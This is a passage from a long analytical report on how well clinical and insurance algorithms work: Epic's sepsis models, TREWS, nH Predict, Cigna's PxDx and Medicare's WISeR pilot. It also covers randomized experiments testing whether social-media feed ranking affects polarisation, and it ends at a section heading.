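Another Epic score, the deterioration index, performed better. It predicts deaths and unplanned moves to intensive care, and its average AUC in outside studies was 0.79, almost exactly what Epic had reported. This may be partly because hospitals record deaths and transfers much more reliably than the onset of sepsis.

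A later Michigan study tested directly whether the sepsis model was following doctors' suspicions. Researchers took the scores that the software had already produced for about 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. They then calculated the model's AUC using three different cut-off times. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* gives the results:

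| Scores included | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only before a clinician ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

Guessing would score an AUC of 0.5. Some decline was unavoidable, since any program has less information before doctors order tests. But hospitals buy an early warning for that period, and the model was almost no help then. The AUC of 0.87 could easily have convinced a hospital that the software worked.

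### Epic's reply and its second version

Epic told Tech Brew in 2021 that the Michigan researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the validation and tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also suggested that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would produce fewer false alerts. But the model would then have caught fewer cases than the 33% it caught in the study, and its AUC would still have been 0.63.

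Epic had a stronger argument when it cited a preprint from the University of Colorado's health system, which found Epic's model more accurate than the early-warning score the hospitals were already using. One of the Michigan researchers also accepted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The two sides disagreed about what counted as sepsis and when it began. The researcher thought a definition based on billing codes was too imprecise to be useful to patients or hospitals.

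Epic released a redesigned model in 2022 in response to criticisms of the first version, including that it used antibiotics as inputs and relied on a non-clinical definition of sepsis. The new model replaced the single weighted sum with many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the earlier ones. Hospitals could also adjust it using data from their own past patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. For each system, they chose the threshold that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases included in the study:

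| Health system | AUC | Positive predictive value | Alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 35 | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 26 | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 25% | 22 | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 21 | 20% |

The positive predictive value counts each encounter once, however many alerts it produces. The next column counts every score above the threshold, so it is closer to what staff would face if the hospital did not silence repeated alerts.

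The new version was clearly better. On the same patients, the old one had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. Epic had also largely fixed the fault that the earlier Michigan study exposed. When the researchers used only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a blood culture or another test for sepsis, the new version still had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90. In the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted.

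False alarms remain common, though. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examined 31,951 hospital stays and found about six false alerts for every true one.

Epic advises hospitals to ignore the score during a patient's first hour if a basic blood count is not yet available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases. The researchers also counted only patients who eventually received tests and antibiotics, which left out anyone whose sepsis doctors never recognised. They didn't test whether the alerts saved lives.

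### A sepsis tool with evidence of benefit

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) has stronger evidence to support it. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed it from five years of records at three hospitals. They designed it to account for long-term illnesses that can look like sepsis. After hearing from clinicians, they also set it to raise an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction.

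*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports how TREWS performed over two years at five hospitals. It raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters, or about one for every 15, and caught 82% of sepsis cases. Staff entered an assessment for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 12% for Epic's first version, because the Michigan researchers applied fixed criteria to patients' records, while clinicians at the TREWS hospitals judged each case after seeing the alert, which may have influenced them.

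Adams and colleagues then examined whether a prompt response to TREWS alerts was associated with better survival. The system monitored 590,736 patients, and the main analysis covered 6,877 with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics, according to HealthDay's *Early Warning System Can Identify Sepsis Patients* (2022). When staff confirmed the alert within three hours, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they didn't. If the prompt response caused the whole difference, it would save 33 lives per 1,000 such patients.

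The alert may not have caused all of the difference. TREWS was monitoring every patient in the study, so the researchers compared quick responses with slow ones, not hospitals with and without the software. Staff may respond sooner on a well-run ward, or to a patient whose sepsis is easy to treat. The researchers could adjust for differences that appeared in the records, but doctors don't record everything they see at the bedside.

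The same problem affects a more recent figure from MemorialCare, a Californian health system that uses the tool. Its chief medical officer for physicians, James Leo, said the death rate was 3.6 percentage points lower when staff engaged with an alert, according to MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health’s Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026).

A randomised trial of another sepsis alert in Thailand provides firmer evidence about treatment speed. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving at the emergency department, compared with about 60% under usual care. Such evidence is scarce; *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention in Emergency Care* found that only three of the 11 studies it reviewed assessed patient outcomes or treatment as well as accuracy.

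### Why hospitals bought Epic's model and kept it

By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using Epic's second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first, according to figures Epic gave Wong and colleagues. TREWS has some prominent customers, including the Cleveland Clinic and Johns Hopkins itself, but is used far less widely. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*, published in May 2026, called Epic's first model "a technical flop" and reported that some hospitals had turned it off because of the number of alerts. The headline fits the evidence, since Wong and colleagues also note that TREWS and several other research-based tools have generally reported better accuracy than Epic's new version.

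Epic's main advantage is that hospitals already use its records software. Its chief executive has said that the software holds the records of 54% of American patients, according to the University of Michigan. These hospitals can switch on a score that reads the right data and shows alerts on screens their staff already use. The 2021 Michigan researchers attributed the model's popularity to this ease of integration and to loose federal regulation, according to Healthcare Innovation.

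Buying from someone else takes more work. MemorialCare had to connect TREWS to its records system and redesign how its emergency departments, wards and intensive care units respond to sepsis. It then had to give hundreds or thousands of staff access. Leo credits much of the tool's success to this preparation, so a hospital that skipped it to save money might not get the same results.

Hospitals also have reasons to want a sepsis alert, even a mediocre one. They are judged partly on the quality of their sepsis care, and international guidelines strongly recommend screening patients for sepsis. A hospital that turned off Epic's alert would have to replace it or defend having none.

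A poor alert can take up little staff time. If staff at Michigan had spent five minutes on each of the 6,971 stays that the model flagged, the total would have been about 580 hours in ten months, or roughly a third of one full-time nurse's working time. Repeated alerts would raise that total, which also leaves out the harm done when tired staff ignore a correct warning. A hospital's accounts would include the bill for replacing the software, but they rarely record that harm as a cost of keeping it.

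Many hospitals also didn't know how well the model worked for their own patients, because few had tested it locally. But even the University of Michigan's hospital, whose own researchers had published an evaluation, used Epic's first version for its alerts for more than three years afterwards, until it moved to the second in November 2024. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions silently and compare them, but the four health systems depended on the alerts for patient care and could not switch them off.

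FDA clearance and Medicare payments may now help an outside tool compete. In April the FDA (2026) cleared the version of TREWS sold by Bayesian Health, a company founded by Suchi Saria, one of the system's developers. The company describes it as the first cleared tool that continuously monitors patients for sepsis. In September, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare had approved an add-on payment for it. The payment would offset part of the cost that makes hospitals stay with the tool that came with their records software. TREWS starts with better evidence than CAD had when Medicare began paying extra for it, but its apparent benefit depends on staff answering an alert within three hours, which buying the software doesn't guarantee.

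## 2019 to 2026: Insurers and Medicare use algorithms to decide what care is covered

An insurer can save money when software wrongly advises against paying for care, whereas a hospital gains nothing when its sepsis alert is wrong. Insurers control much of their spending through prior authorization, which requires a doctor to get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) describes prior authorization as one of the few tools insurers have for limiting unnecessary care, but says it can also delay or block needed care.

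Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run, routinely require prior authorization, while government-run traditional Medicare has rarely required it. The US government pays these insurers a set amount for each member, so they have a reason to spend less on care.

In 2023 Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused about 3.2 million requests, 6.4% of the total, according to data they reported to the government. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals and at least partly won 81.7% of those appeals, or about 306,000. About 2.8 million refusals went unchallenged.

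Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 treatments that cost $5,000 each, and patients appeal and win at those rates. The insurer pays $480,000 for 96 of the treatments and saves about $4.5 million on the rest. If each appeal costs $300 to handle, the savings from one unchallenged refusal cover 16 appeals. The insurer saves the same amount whether the unchallenged refusals were right or wrong, unless patients become sicker and need more expensive care while it still covers them.

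### nH Predict and the discharge date

After a stroke, a fall or an operation, many older patients spend some weeks in a nursing home for rehabilitation. Software called nH Predict estimates how long they will need to stay. It compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of about six million earlier patients. Its maker, naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages these stays for several insurers.

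In March 2023 the STAT reporters Casey Ross and Bob Herman described the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman with a shattered shoulder. The software predicted that she would need 16.6 days of care, and her insurer stopped paying on day 17. Her records showed she was in severe pain and could not yet dress herself or push a walker. More than a year later, a federal judge ruled that the insurer should have kept paying and called its decision "at best, speculative".

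A predicted length of stay can be accurate on average and still be a poor rule for ending care. If similar patients typically stay 17 days, some will be ready to leave after 10 and others will need 30. Past stays are also only a proxy for how much care patients needed, since they partly reflect when insurers stopped paying.

That November, STAT reported, based on internal documents, that naviHealth had told its case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the software's predictions, and later within 1%. For a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. Even if the target applied only on average, one patient who stayed five days longer than predicted would have to be offset by others who left early. Employees told STAT that they risked discipline or dismissal if they missed the target.

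UnitedHealth replied that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations". It said nH Predict helps staff, families and nursing homes plan care, and that decisions follow Medicare's rules and the terms of the patient's plan. This may accurately describe the formal procedure, in which a doctor signs each refusal. But a target of 1% would make the prediction the default and give staff good reason to follow it.

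### What the Senate inquiry found

In October 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published refusal rates obtained from insurers. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its refusal rate for nursing homes was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019.

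The rates rose as UnitedHealthcare was automating more of its reviews and giving naviHealth more of the work. That makes the software a plausible cause, but the insurer also changed its staff and procedures in the same period. The figures do not separate these effects or show how many of the extra refusals were wrong. UnitedHealth said the report misrepresented its practices.

The inquiry also found that a UnitedHealthcare working group met in December 2022 to explore whether software could predict which refusals patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to correct its mistakes before patients had to appeal, or to refuse care mainly to people who were unlikely to appeal. The report did not establish that UnitedHealthcare had done either.

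### The claim of a 90% error rate

In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. Their complaint alleged that nH Predict had an error rate of over 90%, based on how often patients won when they appealed its refusals. It also alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

Taken at face value, these figures mean that 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals, of which 180 would succeed. Nobody would re-examine the other 99,800 refusals, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were correct, to 99.98%, if all of them were wrong.

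The likely rate depends on who appeals. Each row below is consistent with 200 appeals and 180 successes:

| Share of all refusals that were wrong | Appeals against wrong refusals | Appeals against correct refusals | Relative chance of appealing a wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 of 10,000 | 20 of 90,000 | 81 times as high |
| 50% | 180 of 50,000 | 20 of 50,000 | 9 times as high |
| 90% | 180 of 90,000 | 20 of 10,000 | The same |

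The true error rate would be 90% only if patients were equally likely to appeal wrong and correct refusals. People usually appeal when they think they have a strong case, so the true rate is probably lower. It could be higher if the patients with the strongest cases were too ill to appeal.

A successful appeal may also reflect new medical records that the insurer had not seen. High success rates are normal across the industry. A 2018 report by the government's health inspector general found that 75% of Medicare Advantage refusals were overturned on appeal, according to Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*. That figure covers all kinds of refusals, including many that people made without an algorithm like nH Predict.

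A random sample of refusals would give a much better estimate. A 2022 inspector general report used one, drawn from refusals that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in June 2019. Reviewers found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. This is far below 90%, but the sample covered many kinds of treatment, so the error rate for nursing-home care could be very different.

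In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the lawsuit's claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families pursue claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, which said that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. He did not decide whether the refusals were wrong. The two sides then began exchanging evidence. An industry blog, Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*, gave 29 April 2026 as the deadline for UnitedHealth to hand over tens of thousands of documents about nH Predict, although it appears to misname the case.

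### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna, another large insurer, had doctors sign its refusals, but they spent almost no time on each one. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". For each test or treatment billed, the software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of those for which Cigna would cover it. If it wasn't, the bill went to a company doctor, who could reject many bills at once without opening a patient's file.

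Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours. At $150 an hour, that would have raised the cost of review from $15,000 to $3.75 million.

Cigna said that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, and helped it pay doctors faster for routine care. It also pointed out that the system reviewed bills after patients had received care, so it did not deny anyone treatment. But patients could still end up with the bill, and neither the list nor a doctor who never opened the file could identify an unusual patient who had needed the test.

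### Medicare brings AI review to six states

In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot of prior authorization in traditional Medicare. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state, a technology company uses AI to help review doctors' requests.

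WISeR began with 13 services, listed in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* from the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell. They include steroid injections for back pain, surgery to fuse bones in the neck, implanted nerve stimulators, arthroscopic surgery for arthritic knees, and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. In 2024, about 207,500 patients in the six states received at least one of the services that KFF analysed. Nationally, 86% of patients who received these services were treated for orthopaedic pain.

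Doctors can also treat first and let the company review the bill before Medicare pays, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's spending watchdog. If the company refuses a request made before treatment, the doctor can resubmit it as often as they like and ask to speak to one of the company's clinicians. But a formal appeal is possible only after the doctor has given the treatment and Medicare has refused the bill, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide*. Someone therefore has to risk the cost of the treatment before an appeal can begin.

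### A payment for each refusal that stands

The contractors that normally process Medicare claims receive the cost of their reviews. A WISeR company instead earns a share of what Medicare saves on each refusal that stands:

payment = average cost of the treatment × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The discount reflects the share of such claims that Medicare was already refusing in 2025. The quality multiplier is 100% for companies with good scores, 95% for middling ones and 90% for the worst.

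For a treatment that costs Medicare $1,000 on average, with a 5% discount, a company with good scores earns $237.50 if it refuses the request and the refusal stands, and nothing if it approves the request. The worst quality score reduces the payment by $23.75, which the company could make up by issuing 11% more refusals that stand.

CMS says the scheme discourages wrong refusals. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains that a company can earn only one payment per patient for a given service and must pay for reviewing resubmissions. The company loses its payment if the refusal is later overturned. CMS also audits decisions, and it can withhold money or remove a company from the pilot.

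These safeguards depend heavily on doctors resubmitting refused requests. Suppose a company wrongly refuses the $1,000 treatment, and reviewing a resubmission costs it $30. The company earns $237.50 if the doctor gives up and loses $30 if the doctor resubmits and wins. Unless an audit catches it, a wrong refusal is profitable on average if more than about 11% of doctors give up. This calculation shows that companies have an incentive to refuse wrongly, but it isn't evidence that any company has acted on it.

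### Refusals and delays in the first months

The digital-rights group EFF sued CMS in March 2026 and obtained internal records of the pilot. The records show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of the companies, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more requests than it approved. CMS expects an answer within three days, but one request went unanswered for 83 days.

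Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about problems, which Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes:

| State | Company | Problem CMS raised |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Arizona | Zyter | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
| Washington | Virtix Health | Blank or incomplete letters and questionable patterns of refusals |
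| Ohio | Innovaccer | Online portal not working a month after it was due to open |

Genzeon accepted full responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical faults and a rushed start, and said its clinical reviews were unaffected. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was unfinished, according to EFF. Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready, so the early problems in Ohio cannot all have come from an algorithm denying too many requests.

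In Texas, the company Cohere Health approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after a physician's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Of every 1,000 requests, about 380 were not approved at first, and about 220 of those were approved later. The reviewers evidently did more than endorse the initial result, but the patients behind those 220 requests had to wait for approval.

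Medicare Advantage insurers approve 92% of requests nationally, according to the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM). That figure covers every kind of request, whereas CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected overuse or fraud, so the national rate doesn't show that Cohere was too strict.

### What patients went through

Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle, has a spinal condition that makes standing painful. The company reviewing his case refused him a steroid injection three times, according to BBC Science Focus's *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*. He offered to pay for it himself, which could have cost him $600. He has since had the procedure but did not yet know whether he owed the money.

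Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman, waited more than seven weeks for an injection that was approved only on resubmission or appeal. Cantwell's office says he could not drive or leave the house in the meantime. In Oklahoma, the cattle farmer Bill Curry spent ten hours on the road for two clinic visits because he learned only at the first that he now needed approval. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that the clinic then asked him to come a third time to fill in a form about how he felt.

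A survey of 16 Washington hospitals suggests that such delays were common there. Procedures that used to take about two weeks to arrange were taking four to eight. The state's hospital association ran the survey and Cantwell, who wants to end WISeR, published it, so neither is a neutral source. But CMS records also show that companies often missed the three-day limit. One Washington clinic told BBC Science Focus that its waits had fallen from up to a month to about a week.

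This is good evidence that WISeR delayed care and left some people in pain for longer, but much weaker evidence about the AI itself. Most of these patients previously needed no approval, so a scheme with only human reviewers would also have delayed their care. A fair test of the software would compare its errors and speed with those of human reviewers handling the same requests under the same rules.

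Jeremy Friese, chief executive of Humata Health, which reviews requests in Oklahoma, says his company's AI can only approve requests, and that a nurse or doctor takes over if it can't find the information it needs. He puts its accuracy at 88%, but doesn't say how many of the errors are wrong approvals and how many are requests it should have approved. The AI can still affect refusals, because it decides which requests go to people whose employer earns money from refusing them.

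### The case about wasteful care

The government's argument for WISeR starts with how doctors make decisions without it. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each procedure, so they too have a financial incentive, which is to do more. The government cites an estimate by Medicare's independent advisers that the programme spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with minimal benefit. One clear example is arthroscopic surgery for an arthritic knee, a WISeR service that relieved pain no better than a sham operation in a 2002 randomised trial of 180 patients.

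Skin substitutes are the most expensive example. Medicare's spending on them rose from $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, when they made up 83% of all spending on the services KFF analysed. Government inspectors found unusual billing and several cases of fraud.

Prior authorization is a poor remedy for this growth, though, because the growth came mainly from higher prices. The average payment rose from $2,300 to $21,200 per service. In January 2026 CMS set a national rate for skin substitutes of about $127 per square centimetre, compared with an average of $1,470 in 2024. The new rate involves no algorithm, and CMS expects it to cut spending on these products by nearly 90%.

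Spending on the other services was only about $2 billion nationally in 2024, and since 2019 it had grown more slowly than Medicare's overall spending on outpatient and doctors' services. If the six pilot states account for a fifth of that $2 billion, in line with their share of patients, WISeR is reviewing roughly $400 million of such care a year. If 15% of that were refused and the refusals stood, Medicare would avoid spending $60 million, and the companies would receive up to $15 million of it. CMS has not published how much of the refused care was useless or what hospitals spend on the extra paperwork, and both figures are needed to judge whether the remaining $45 million is worth the delays.

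### Why the pilot continues

CMS's answers to Congress may provide some of this information. A June 2026 letter from the Office of Representative DelBene (2026) asked CMS how often doctors appeal refusals, how often they win, and what share of refused requests Medicare eventually pays for. Even with these figures, the error rate among refusals that nobody challenges would remain unknown.

CMS has demanded fixes to the problems but kept the scheme in place. It also lets companies exempt doctors whose requests they usually approve. Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026) sets the approval threshold at 80%, and exemptions last a year. This focuses review on the doctors most likely to need it and should spare reliable doctors much of the paperwork.

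GAO concluded in May that CMS should have submitted the WISeR pilot to Congress before starting it. A House committee voted in June to cut off the pilot's funding, but in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against a separate attempt to repeal it. WISeR was still running in early December under a temporary spending law due to expire on 11 December. An internal plan from 2025 listed cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions to the pilot.

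### Laws that require a clinician

Several states have responded to cases like nH Predict and PxDx by requiring a person to make the final decision. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI refuse care on medical grounds and has required a doctor or other qualified professional to decide. Texas restricted automated refusals in September 2025. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each refusal on medical grounds and use independent judgement.

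These laws leave out many patients. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage and the plans that large employers fund themselves. WISeR follows federal rules even in Texas and Arizona. But in February 2024, CMS told Medicare Advantage insurers that they could use an algorithm to predict the length of a nursing-home stay but could not end coverage based on the prediction alone.

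There is little evidence that such rules have changed how often insurers refuse care. Cigna's doctors were already signing every PxDx refusal, and WISeR requires a clinician to review each refusal. If a law requires only a clinician's decision, a doctor can comply in 1.2 seconds. Malpractice law adds little pressure to take longer, because it mainly concerns the doctors who treat patients. Arizona's requirement of independent judgement is stricter, but to enforce it a regulator would need to know how long reviewers spend on each case, whether they open the patient's records, and how often they overrule the software.

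## 2021 to 2026: Experiments on whether ranking systems cause harm

A feed can make someone angrier or more depressed without leaving any record comparable to the letter a patient gets when an insurer refuses to pay for a nursing home. To show that a ranking system did harm, researchers therefore have to estimate how the same people would have fared with a different feed.

Records of what people watched cannot show whether recommendations cause harm. Suppose a man watches dozens of conspiracy films and YouTube recommends more of them. The recommendations may have drawn him in, or YouTube may be suggesting the films because he subscribed to the channels himself. His viewing history could look the same either way. *Systematic review*, which surveys research on YouTube recommendations and problematic content, found that most studies had ignored how YouTube adapts to each user.

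Researchers can get around this problem by assigning feeds at random, as companies do in A/B tests. They can do this with the platform's cooperation, or on a platform that lets users switch feeds. They can also use browser extensions that rearrange a feed before it reaches the screen. Extensions can test rankings that no company offers, but the experiments below could use them only on desktop computers. Researchers can also set up automated accounts that follow every recommendation or ignore them all. These accounts show what the software recommends to someone with a given history, but not whether the recommendations change people's opinions.

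To describe what a feed promotes, researchers compare it with a newest-first feed:

amplification = (share of posts in the ranked feed ÷ share in the newest-first feed) − 1

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) uses automated accounts that browse X's ranked and newest-first feeds to measure how much the ranking amplifies certain kinds of post. For example, if 12% of the ranked posts and 10% of the newest-first posts are insulting, this kind of measure puts the amplification of insults at 20%. The paper warns that what an account does in one feed may change what X shows it in the other.

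### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

The largest experiments needed Meta's help. Academics from several American universities worked with the company's researchers during the 2020 US election and published their first results in July 2023. Meta paid for the research and controlled access to the data, but it could not block publication of the findings.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen users of Facebook and Instagram a newest-first feed for three months, while others kept the usual ranking. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. The researchers had predicted that the newest-first feed would reduce polarisation, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

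The new feed changed what people saw, though not always for the better. These figures come from the researchers' own summary in Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*:

| Type of content | Change on Facebook | Change on Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Political | +15.2% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | +68.8% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | −43% | No decrease |

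Removing the ranking also cut the time people spent on the platforms by about 21%. Participants with the usual ranking spent 73% more time each day than the average US user, while those with the newest-first feed spent 37% more. If the average user spent 100 minutes, those figures would be 173 and 137 minutes.

After three months, the researchers detected no effect on political knowledge, on how far apart people were on the issues, or on affective polarisation, which means dislike of the opposing party and its supporters.

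Two other experiments in the project also left polarisation unchanged. One removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, which cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Participants knew less about the news as a result, because reshares had also brought them reliable stories. The other, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for participants in a sample of 23,377 users. It found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

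The experiments can't support the broad claim made by Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, who presented the results as showing little evidence that social media causes affective polarisation. They changed the feeds of people, many of whom had used Facebook for years, while everyone else kept posting for an audience with ranked feeds. For example, showing a few thousand Americans their feeds in date order would not have given the Polish party that blamed Facebook for its negative posts any reason to soften them.

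### The emergency settings

Facebook's ranking at the time also differed somewhat from its usual one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Facebook introduced 63 "break-glass" changes around the election, some of which favoured trustworthy news. The 2023 paper on newest-first feeds had not reported these changes. Using a separate set of Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% after election day.

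This matters most for the finding that ranking reduced people's exposure to untrustworthy sources. The ranked feed had about 59 posts from these sources for every 100 in the newest-first feed. If the emergency settings caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment, the normal ranking would have shown about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76), a reduction of 22% rather than 41%. The true correction is probably smaller, because little more than half of the experiment took place after election day.

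The criticism weakens the result on polarisation less. A calmer ranked feed could have hidden some of the harm the normal one does, but a newer paper from the same project makes it unlikely that misinformation caused much of this hidden harm. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports that cutting exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% for several months had no measurable effect on attitudes, even among people who had previously seen a lot of such content.

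### Angrier posts on Twitter

The best evidence that ranking promotes hostility is a February 2023 audit of Twitter, described in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Smitha Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated these tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

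The team found that ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24). Reading them also left people feeling worse about that side (by 0.17). Standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and an effect of 0.1 would move a typical case from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

A newest-first comparison removes the effect of choosing whom to follow, but people might still want the angriest posts from the accounts they follow and have no way to ask for them. Milli's team therefore asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Participants valued ranked tweets slightly more than newest-first tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but valued ranked political tweets less, by 0.18, so users' preferences do not fully explain the extra anger.

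Ranking tweets by what users say they value would create a different problem. When the researchers put the tweets that users valued most at the top, anger and hostility fell, but almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

The audit measured reactions to individual tweets, so it can't show whether the feelings lasted.

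### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether a week of hostile political posts changes how people feel. In summer 2024 they recruited 1,256 American X users whose feeds included some politics. A browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including contempt for the other party and support for political violence. It classed posts with at least four of these features as hostile.

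The experiment lasted ten days, and the extension did not change feeds for the first three. It then moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds, which cut the number they saw by 91%. For others, it added hostile posts that matched their politics. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science* in 2025, reports an experiment that changed how many hostile posts people saw. Those who saw fewer ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees cooler. The paper compares each shift with about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. However, the 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be very small. Participants also felt less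 angry while scrolling when hostile posts were rarer, but this effect had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

X would also want to know whether the change reduces engagement. The researchers found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group. That difference could be due to chance, but a fall of about a sixth would worry a platform if it were real.

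The experiment shows that hostile posts can polarise people, but not how much of that polarisation comes from X's ranking, because removing 91% of hostile posts is a much bigger change than switching to a newest-first feed.

### Turning X's ranking on

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) directly compared X's ranked feed with its newest-first feed. In 2023 X let users choose between the two, so the researchers could run an experiment without the company's involvement. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the feeds and paid them to keep using it for about seven weeks.

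Unlike the Facebook experiment, this one included people who had not been using the ranked feed. About a quarter of the participants had already chosen the newest-first feed, and some of them switched to the ranked one. Of those who switched, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. They were also more likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively (40.9% compared with 33.4%). Across all questions on policy and current events, opinion moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction.

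Turning the ranking off did not move opinion back. Among people who started with the ranked feed, those who switched to newest-first differed from the rest by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The accounts people followed may explain the difference. The ranking showed more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. It also promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists, whose posts would still reach them in a newest-first feed, so turning the ranking off would not undo all of its effects.

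This plausibly explains why the Facebook experiment found no change in political attitudes. It explains less about affective polarisation, which did not change on X whether people turned the ranking on or off. People who had chosen a newest-first feed may also differ from other users in ways the survey did not measure, and only 1,206 of them completed the study.

The concern is that a company's ranking can move political opinion without users noticing, even if the company doesn't intend it. A shift towards conservative or liberal opinions is not in itself a harm. An earlier study found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing posts in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* found a Republican skew in what TikTok recommended to automated accounts, but such accounts can't show whether the videos changed anyone's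 mind.

### Alternatives to the companies' rankings

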